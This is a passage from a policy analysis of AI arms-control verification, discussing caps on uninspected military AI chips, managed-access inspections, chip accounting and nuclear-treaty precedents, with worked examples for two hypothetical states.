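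A military would also worry about implants. According to nacicankaya, researchers have sabotaged chips by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuits, and even an electron microscope can barely detect the change. The glass splitters are one answer. Harack and colleagues suggest another, in which both sides manufacture simple checking devices together in an older type of chip factory.

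Even a device that sends only permitted data could leak information through its timing. nacicankaya cites an estimate that someone could hide up to about 82,000 bits per second in the timing of packets on a one-gigabit link. At that rate, leaking a model with a trillion parameters would take about six years, but leaking a page of text would take less than a second. Releasing the packets at a steady pace would prevent most of this leakage.

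Power readings could expose workload patterns. Measurements taken a thousand times a second can reveal data from a chip even when it uses confidential computing. Averaged readings don't carry the same risk if the averaging period is long enough to hide surges in military demand.

An inspection's final answer can also reveal secrets. Twenty yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among a million, so an inspector free to choose any question might learn a great deal about a secret program. The host could insist on reviewing every test beforehand, but it could then prepare its model to pass. Harack and colleagues propose letting the host examine the testing equipment while keeping some of the test questions secret. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* offers a way to measure how much an inspector learns from a procedure beyond what he already knew, which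 the two sides could use to negotiate a limit. Nobody appears to have agreed on such a measure for AI.

Some military data centers keep their location secret as well as their work. For these, Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in a shipping container. Both sides would inspect and seal it at a joint facility, and the military could then move it anywhere while its sensors continued to report. A rival might set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and work out the container's position from when the sensors registered it. Shielding and less precise sensors would make that harder. The proposal is highly speculative, as its designers say, but it would let a state show how many chips it had at a secret site without revealing where the site is.

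### Fewer visitors and more devices

To protect military secrets, Article VII of the MIRI draft treaty would use more automated checks at sensitive facilities than at ordinary ones and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Unlike a national security exclusion, this would keep classified facilities within the inspection system. It would also suit a military that fears what an engineer might notice inside the building, and sensors can work all year, while inspectors visit for a few days.

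Human inspectors are ready to do this work, but the devices are not. Scher and Thiergart, writing at the same institute, emphasize that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Under Article VII, inspectors would lose some of that access at sensitive facilities. If the treaty took effect before the devices were reliable, military sites would have the weakest checks. Negotiators could avoid this by reducing physical access only after a device had passed agreed tests.

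One automated check may be nearly ready, since it would need only minor changes to existing technology. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry a model's text answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips normally exchange in training. Inspectors would not have to see any code. If all its links were fast, the 2,000-chip hall could reach 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks, while a single group of 128 would need about seven and a half months.

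A military could object that the slow links would stop it from using the whole hall for one urgent job. The inspectors would worry that researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections. Harack and colleagues assume that such distributed training will eventually lose little efficiency, in which case the slow links would offer much less protection.

### What inspectors could check now

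| Claim about the classified hall | How to check it | State of the method in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It holds 2,000 chips | Open a random sample of servers | Usable now |
| It draws no more power than 2,000 chips need | Read a meter outside, averaged over the visit | Usable now, but does not identify the work |
| Its chips can't easily train a model together | Inspect the cables and limit the speed between groups | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
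| It carried out no training run above a low limit | Sealed records and reruns in a joint data center | Needs years of development |
| Its model passed agreed safety tests | Run the tests under confidential computing | Basic tools exist, but may not withstand a state's attack |
| Its users followed detailed rules on AI weapons | No adequate method | Likely to remain very difficult |

Interviews and protected whistleblowing are also available now, and Baker and colleagues count them as separate layers of verification. Both depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. At a classified site, the law would have to protect cleared staff who reported a breach.

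The methods available now could be enough to check a small hall under a treaty with a high training limit. Under a limit as low as MIRI's, the treaty's parties would need the methods that have not yet been developed, or would have to accept that inspectors could not rule out a violation in such a hall.

Working technology would not guarantee an agreement. The Trilateral Initiative's working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent IAEA verification. This was generous, since inspectors had not yet authenticated a barrier themselves, but technical problems did not end the project. According to Shea, the United States and Russia were close to a model agreement in November 2001, but the new Bush and Putin administrations had already begun to lose interest. They closed the project the following year and left any agreements with the IAEA for later negotiation.

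A short answer can also lead to a dispute over whether the system worked properly. Both American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when diagnostic information was hidden, and Langner and colleagues wrote that tracing them took a great deal of time. If a similar system reported that a military data center had broken a treaty, the host could blame a malfunction. The inspectors could not examine the data to check, and the host might refuse to show the evidence that would clear the host. A treaty would need a procedure for repeating the test, perhaps in a second joint data center, before either government acted on the result.

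The governments would also have to agree on where to put the joint data center, since a state that left the treaty could seize whatever was on its territory. American officials would have to decide whether hashes of classified traffic were themselves classified. If Congress adopted restrictions like those on nuclear information, the officials might conclude that they could not hand over the hashes.

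## How could withheld military compute be limited?

A treaty could limit how much compute a state withholds from inspection without revealing what the withheld chips do. These limits could take effect sooner than the technical checks for classified halls, many of which still need years of development. They would work much better under a treaty that allowed large training runs than one that allowed only small ones. No AI agreement has tried such limits, so the case for them relies on arms control precedents and arithmetic.

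### A cap on chips or power

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement has to be under its controls. It follows that a state should withhold no more chips than would be too few to complete a prohibited training run in the time available. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the cap:

largest number of withheld chips = training limit ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds available)

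With the same assumptions as before, keeping a year's output below 10²⁴ operations allows:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 79 chips

| Training limit | Chips a state could withhold | Power they would draw | Chips on MIRI's faster assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI draft) | 79 | 110 kilowatts | 32 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (earlier examples) | 7,900 | 11 megawatts | 3,200 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 40,000 | 56 megawatts | 16,000 |

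A cap of 79 chips would cover about ten servers. The invented hall's 2,000 chips are about 25 times that cap, so a limit this strict leaves almost no room for uninspected military use. Under the loosest limit in the table, a state could withhold 20 such halls. Even that limit would not let the United States withhold all of El Capitan, which has 46,080 chips.

The last column assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as 16-bit, and 50 percent utilization, as Scher and colleagues did when they chose the threshold of 16 H100s in their draft treaty. Negotiators who disagreed about these assumptions would arrive at caps that differed by a factor of 2.5. They would also have to decide how long a secret training run to assume. A five-year run would need only a fifth as many chips as a one-year run, though few governments would want to train a model that slowly while methods were improving.

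The cap has to cover all of a country's withheld chips together, since engineers could link several small sites. It also has to account for chip speed, or a military could double its capacity by replacing old chips with faster ones. Scher and colleagues count in H100-equivalents for this reason. A cap on electrical power would be easier to check from outside, but it would allow more computing as chips became more efficient.

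Satellites would probably reveal a large breach. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A state that secretly doubled a 40,000-chip allowance at a single site would therefore run a considerable risk of detection. Doubling a 79-chip allowance would take only ten more servers, which satellites could not find.

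The cap applies only to chips that nobody inspects. The armed forces could use as many others as they liked, as long as inspectors could count them under managed access. This addresses the objection generals would raise, that they can't predict how many chips they will need in a war.

### A narrow definition with stated reasons

A cap on withheld compute is of little use if a state can dispute which chips count towards it. The treaty could allow an exclusion only for a marked room where chips process formally classified information, and only if managed access would expose that information. The state would declare the number of chips, the start date and a reason from an agreed list, such as weapons design, intelligence analysis or a command network.

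A definition based on "military use" would be much harder to apply because a civilian AI model can look the same as a military one. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this to a problem under the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two had identical first stages. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but AI models give off no comparable signal.

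Officials might give the same vague reason every time, and a precise one could reveal a secret program. But even a general reason would commit the state to a claim. If the state had listed a data hall as a command network and a leaked document showed a commercial training run there, the false reason would itself be a breach. The American nuclear exclusion requires no explanation, so there would be no false statement to expose.

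### A declared total without locations

States could also declare how many chips they withhold without saying where. Inspectors could not count those chips, but they could compare the total with an estimate from everything else they know:

withheld chips = chips made or imported − chips counted at open sites − chips destroyed under supervision

The public figures are too rough for this comparison. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Governments could get better figures from chip makers' sales records, and Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programs bought most of their chips through traceable channels. But they also estimate that smugglers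 have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That range is far wider than a 40,000-chip cap, so at first the comparison would expose only a very large lie. It would become more useful as recorded chips replaced old ones that wore out.

Officials who worry about what a compute total reveals could round it and share it confidentially. States have exchanged more sensitive facts. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

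A sealed list could make the total harder to manipulate. The state would write down each withheld site and its chip count, then give the other side a hash of each entry. If satellite images later showed an unfamiliar data center, the state could reveal only that site's entry to prove it had already counted it. Blank entries would hide the number of sites.

### Separate sites for classified work

If an exclusion is read broadly, a small classified hall could exempt an entire commercial campus on the same site from inspection. A treaty could prevent this by giving states a year or two to move classified work elsewhere, then refusing an exclusion for any site that also held commercial chips. After that, if officials turned inspectors away from a commercial campus, they would breach the treaty regardless of their reason.

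Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, because inspections there are more likely to expose secrets. They also favor separating AI chips from other computers, since a building's total power use reveals little about AI if other machines that use a lot of power share the supply. They judge this second step highly feasible within one to two years. The 1991 START I arms control treaty set a precedent by keeping long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier, as Scher and colleagues note.

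Moving classified work to a separate building would cost money, and a company that fine-tuned a military model on its main campus would need a second set of chips. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 2,000 H100s would cost about $62 million. Many military users already use separate classified clouds and would have less to move. The stronger objection is that a building used only for secret work is an obvious target in a war. A government might accept that risk for a known laboratory such as Livermore but not for an intelligence agency's hidden data center, where the limit would have to rely on the declared total instead.

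### Counting chips in and out

At a known site, inspectors could stay outside and count the chips passing through the loading door, as Soviet inspectors watched for missile stages at Magna. If the hall started empty, the number of chips inside would equal arrivals minus departures. In a hall already in use, inspectors would first need to count the chips once under managed access.

Scher and colleagues propose most of the necessary record-keeping for ordinary sites. States would update a register of chips and their serial numbers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until officials had supervised their destruction, so that a state could not report chips as worn out and send them to a secret site. Baker suggests the simpler alternative of storing discarded chips until they are obsolete.

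Inspectors could detect a breach if a chip that was supposed to be in the hall turned up elsewhere, or if the hall used more power than the counted chips could draw. But a chip, unlike a missile stage, fits in a backpack, and no military would let foreigners search its staff every evening. Inspectors could leave the staff entrance unmonitored and accept that a few chips might get out. Smuggling out 1,000 chips one at a time would take 1,000 trips, and 1,000 chips would make little difference if the training limit were high.

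The military might also object that deliveries reveal when a program is growing. Monthly totals would hide the timing of individual shipments, but the other side would still learn roughly how fast the program was expanding, which it would need to know under a cap anyway.

### Expiry dates, and where the submarine model fails

The safeguards rule for naval reactors offers a model for a temporary exclusion. The state says how much material it is removing and agrees on the circumstances in which safeguards will resume. An AI version might let a state withhold 5,000 chips for 12 months, after which they would return to inspection unless the state applied again. If the chips did not return by the deadline, the other side would know that something was wrong.

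But returned chips are much weaker evidence of compliance than returned nuclear fuel. Inspectors can weigh and analyze spent fuel to detect whether enough uranium for a bomb is missing. A chip used for a year in a forbidden training run comes back complete and unchanged, and the model it helped train may already be elsewhere.

An AI treaty would therefore have to limit in advance how much computing the withheld chips could do. The number of chips multiplied by their speed and their time outside inspection would have to stay below the training limit. A sealed electricity meter, installed before the chips were withheld, could make this estimate more precise. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would use about 1 gigawatt-hour, so a lower reading would be evidence that no such run took place. A higher reading would not prove that one did, because serving a finished model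 also uses electricity.

Governments may also want to suspend inspections in a crisis. Baker describes how START I let either side suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces to protect them from attack. The two countries set no limit on how often or how long they could do this, though they agreed that it should be rare. A similar clause for AI would be dangerous, because a state that suspended inspections of a million chips could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations on them in about two weeks. A crisis clause would need to limit the number of chips exempted from inspection as well as the number of days.

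Expiry dates would also force the two sides to review the cap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and a follower. As computing capacity grows during the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the frontier where the countries stopped, and the other side has less time to respond. A fixed cap in H100-equivalents would stop withheld capacity from growing, but it would not limit the growth of commercial capacity, which a government could seize after leaving the treaty.

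Better training methods would weaken a fixed chip cap even if nobody bought another chip. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a 40,000-chip cap would have to shrink to about 13,000 after one year and 4,400 after two to give the same protection, and the training limit would have to shrink at the same rate. The MIRI draft calls for review conferences every three years, by which time the same computing could achieve 27 times as much. To address this, the draft restricts research and lets the head of the treaty's technical body change thresholds immediately for up to 30 days. A military that had built its data halls around the old cap would resist sudden cuts, so an annual schedule agreed in advance would probably last longer.

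### A last-resort inspection

Even with all these limits, some cases can be settled only by a visit. A treaty could exempt excluded sites from routine inspection but still allow a challenge inspection under managed access when other evidence suggested a breach. The inspectors would answer one narrow question, such as whether a data hall held more chips than the state had declared. Counting chips suits this procedure because staff would struggle to remove thousands of them while inspectors watched the exits.

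The draft by Scher and colleagues would require access within 24 hours and allow up to 20 such inspections a year in each country, by inspectors both sides had approved. However, it requires consensus in an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. A version on the website If Anyone Builds It requires a majority instead. That would help only if the council had more members, because with two members both would still have to agree.

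The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, would be stronger. But there is reason to doubt it, because it has never been used and the American president has the power to refuse an inspection. Negotiators could make requests less hostile by having certain facts trigger an inspection automatically, such as a power reading well above what the declared chips could use. They could also penalize refusal. For example, a state that turned inspectors away could lose the right to withhold that site's chips when the exclusion expired.

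### Who approves an exclusion

Both Washington and Beijing would find it easiest to let each state approve its own exclusions. The United States already does so under its nuclear agreement, and Chinese secrecy law gives officials ample grounds for exclusions. This arrangement would let exclusions expand indefinitely unless they were capped. A cap would make it much less dangerous, because each government could choose which chips to withhold but not how many.

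A joint commission could instead approve each exclusion. The MIRI draft has a similar process for civilian work, in which the head of the technical body may authorize larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, and either the United States or China may veto the decision. China might like the equal vote because it prefers bodies in which it has a say. But a government requesting a military exclusion would have to tell its main rival something about a secret program, and each could veto the other's requests in retaliation. Neither is likely to accept these terms for individual sites.

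A commission that set the cap, checked the totals and heard complaints would have a better chance, though American officials might still call it a step towards global governance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's response to a question about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. This is slight evidence that an American administration would also care a great deal about whether China faced the same cap.

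The third possibility is a panel of experts from neutral countries, cleared by both sides. They could read the full justification for an exclusion and report only whether it met the definition. This would give each side more assurance than an unexplained decision and reveal less than a joint commission would. But both governments would have to trust foreigners with some of their most sensitive information, and each would suspect the other of recruiting the experts as spies. American law on nuclear inspections would forbid such disclosures to the IAEA, and Congress might well write the same rule for AI. A panel might be acceptable if it reviewed only disputed cases, at the request of the accused state.

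### What published proposals say

Proposals for AI treaties contain little about how much compute a military may withhold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them. Seven include a register of chip locations and six include challenge inspections, but the comparison has no category for quotas on uninspected military chips. It covers technical feasibility but not legal problems or disputes over sovereignty, where a national security exclusion would arise.

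Scher and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem. Their draft doesn't exclude the military but allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, and they acknowledge that other countries may think even this unfair. The draft doesn't define a sensitive site or limit how many a country may have. If a state could call any data center sensitive, lighter checks could spread in the same way as an exclusion.

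*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes that participating countries build a system to monitor the compute each uses to develop military AI, rather than exclude it from inspection. They might eventually limit that compute as well. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that more compute raises certain risks more predictably in military AI than in AI generally, which the paper does not claim to have confirmed. Governments would also have to give inspectors access to the sites they most want to keep secret.

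Baker has the most helpful proposal for how to start, which is for states to first build an incomplete verification system, with legal powers that let them close its gaps quickly when the political will arises. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research reactors, then all declared nuclear plants, and, after the Gulf War, undeclared ones in many states. Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

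The gaps closed faster where inspectors already had the legal authority to close them. After the discovery of Iraq's secret program, the IAEA found that it could already collect environmental samples and demand earlier design information, and it began to do so. Broader rights of access required the Additional Protocol, which took years because each state had to ratify it. An AI treaty could avoid a similar delay by letting a joint commission lower the cap on withheld chips without a new vote in the US Senate or China's legislature.

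The same history also shows the risk of relying on an incomplete system. The IAEA missed secret nuclear facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria when it had only routine safeguards there, without an Additional Protocol. Even the stronger system works slowly. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement had undeclared material or activities. Nuclear inspectors had time to catch up because a bomb program takes years, but a state with 10,000 withheld chips could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in three days. An incomplete system is therefore a reasonable start only if the training limit is high enough that a violation would take longer than the response.

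Flexible powers can also weaken a system, as negotiators of the IAEA's agreements feared. A commission that can lower the cap might also be given the power to raise it. Negotiators could guard against this by making the cap harder to raise than to lower, for example by requiring ratification only for increases.

### A package for two unequal states

Suppose State A has 10 million AI chips and State B has 1 million, all as fast as H100s. Their treaty bans training runs above 5 × 10²⁶ operations. State A proposes that each state withhold 1 percent of its chips. This favors A, whose 100,000 withheld chips could reach the limit in 145 days, while B's 10,000 would need four years. Because the training limit is the same for both states, the cap on withheld chips should also be the same number for both.

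The chosen limit is 20,000 chips per state, half of what the formula allows, to leave a margin for hidden chips. If a state added a secret site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, it would still need about 16 months to complete a prohibited run.

The full package has six rules:

1. Each state registers its other chips, with serial numbers, and confidentially declares how many it withholds.
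2. It may withhold only chips that process classified information, and it gives a reason from an agreed list.
3. After the first year, withheld chips must be at separate sites.
4. Inspectors count chips at the loading doors of known withheld sites. For secret sites, the state provides a sealed list.
5. Every exclusion expires after 12 months. A joint commission reviews the cap each year and can lower it.
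6. If the evidence suggests that a state has exceeded the cap, the other may request a chip count under managed access. The inspection goes ahead unless both members of the commission vote to stop it.

State A's generals want 50,000 chips for secret work. The package would allow this, but inspectors must be able to count 30,000 of them and check their power use and cables. State B objects that A could turn millions of commercial chips over to its military if the treaty collapsed. The package can't remove that advantage. The MIRI draft would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but a government determined to leave might ignore both requirements.

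In the second year, State A's satellites find a new data center in State B that draws 14 megawatts, enough for 10,000 chips. State B has declared 12,000 withheld chips. If that figure excludes the new site's chips, State B now has 22,000 withheld chips, which is 2,000 over the cap. It could open the new site to routine inspection or return at least 2,000 other chips to inspection. If it says it moved the chips from an older hall, the records from that hall's loading door should show 10,000 leaving. If it does none of these, State A can request a count. Under an unlimited exclusion, State B could simply have said the site was a matter of national security.

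The package would miss 1,000 chips hidden in an ordinary office building, but those chips alone could not complete a prohibited run in any useful time. If the two states had chosen the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, the same chips could complete a prohibited run in 29 days. Under that limit, halving the formula's cap would leave each military about 40 uninspected chips, and the states would need a much better way to find small hidden sites.
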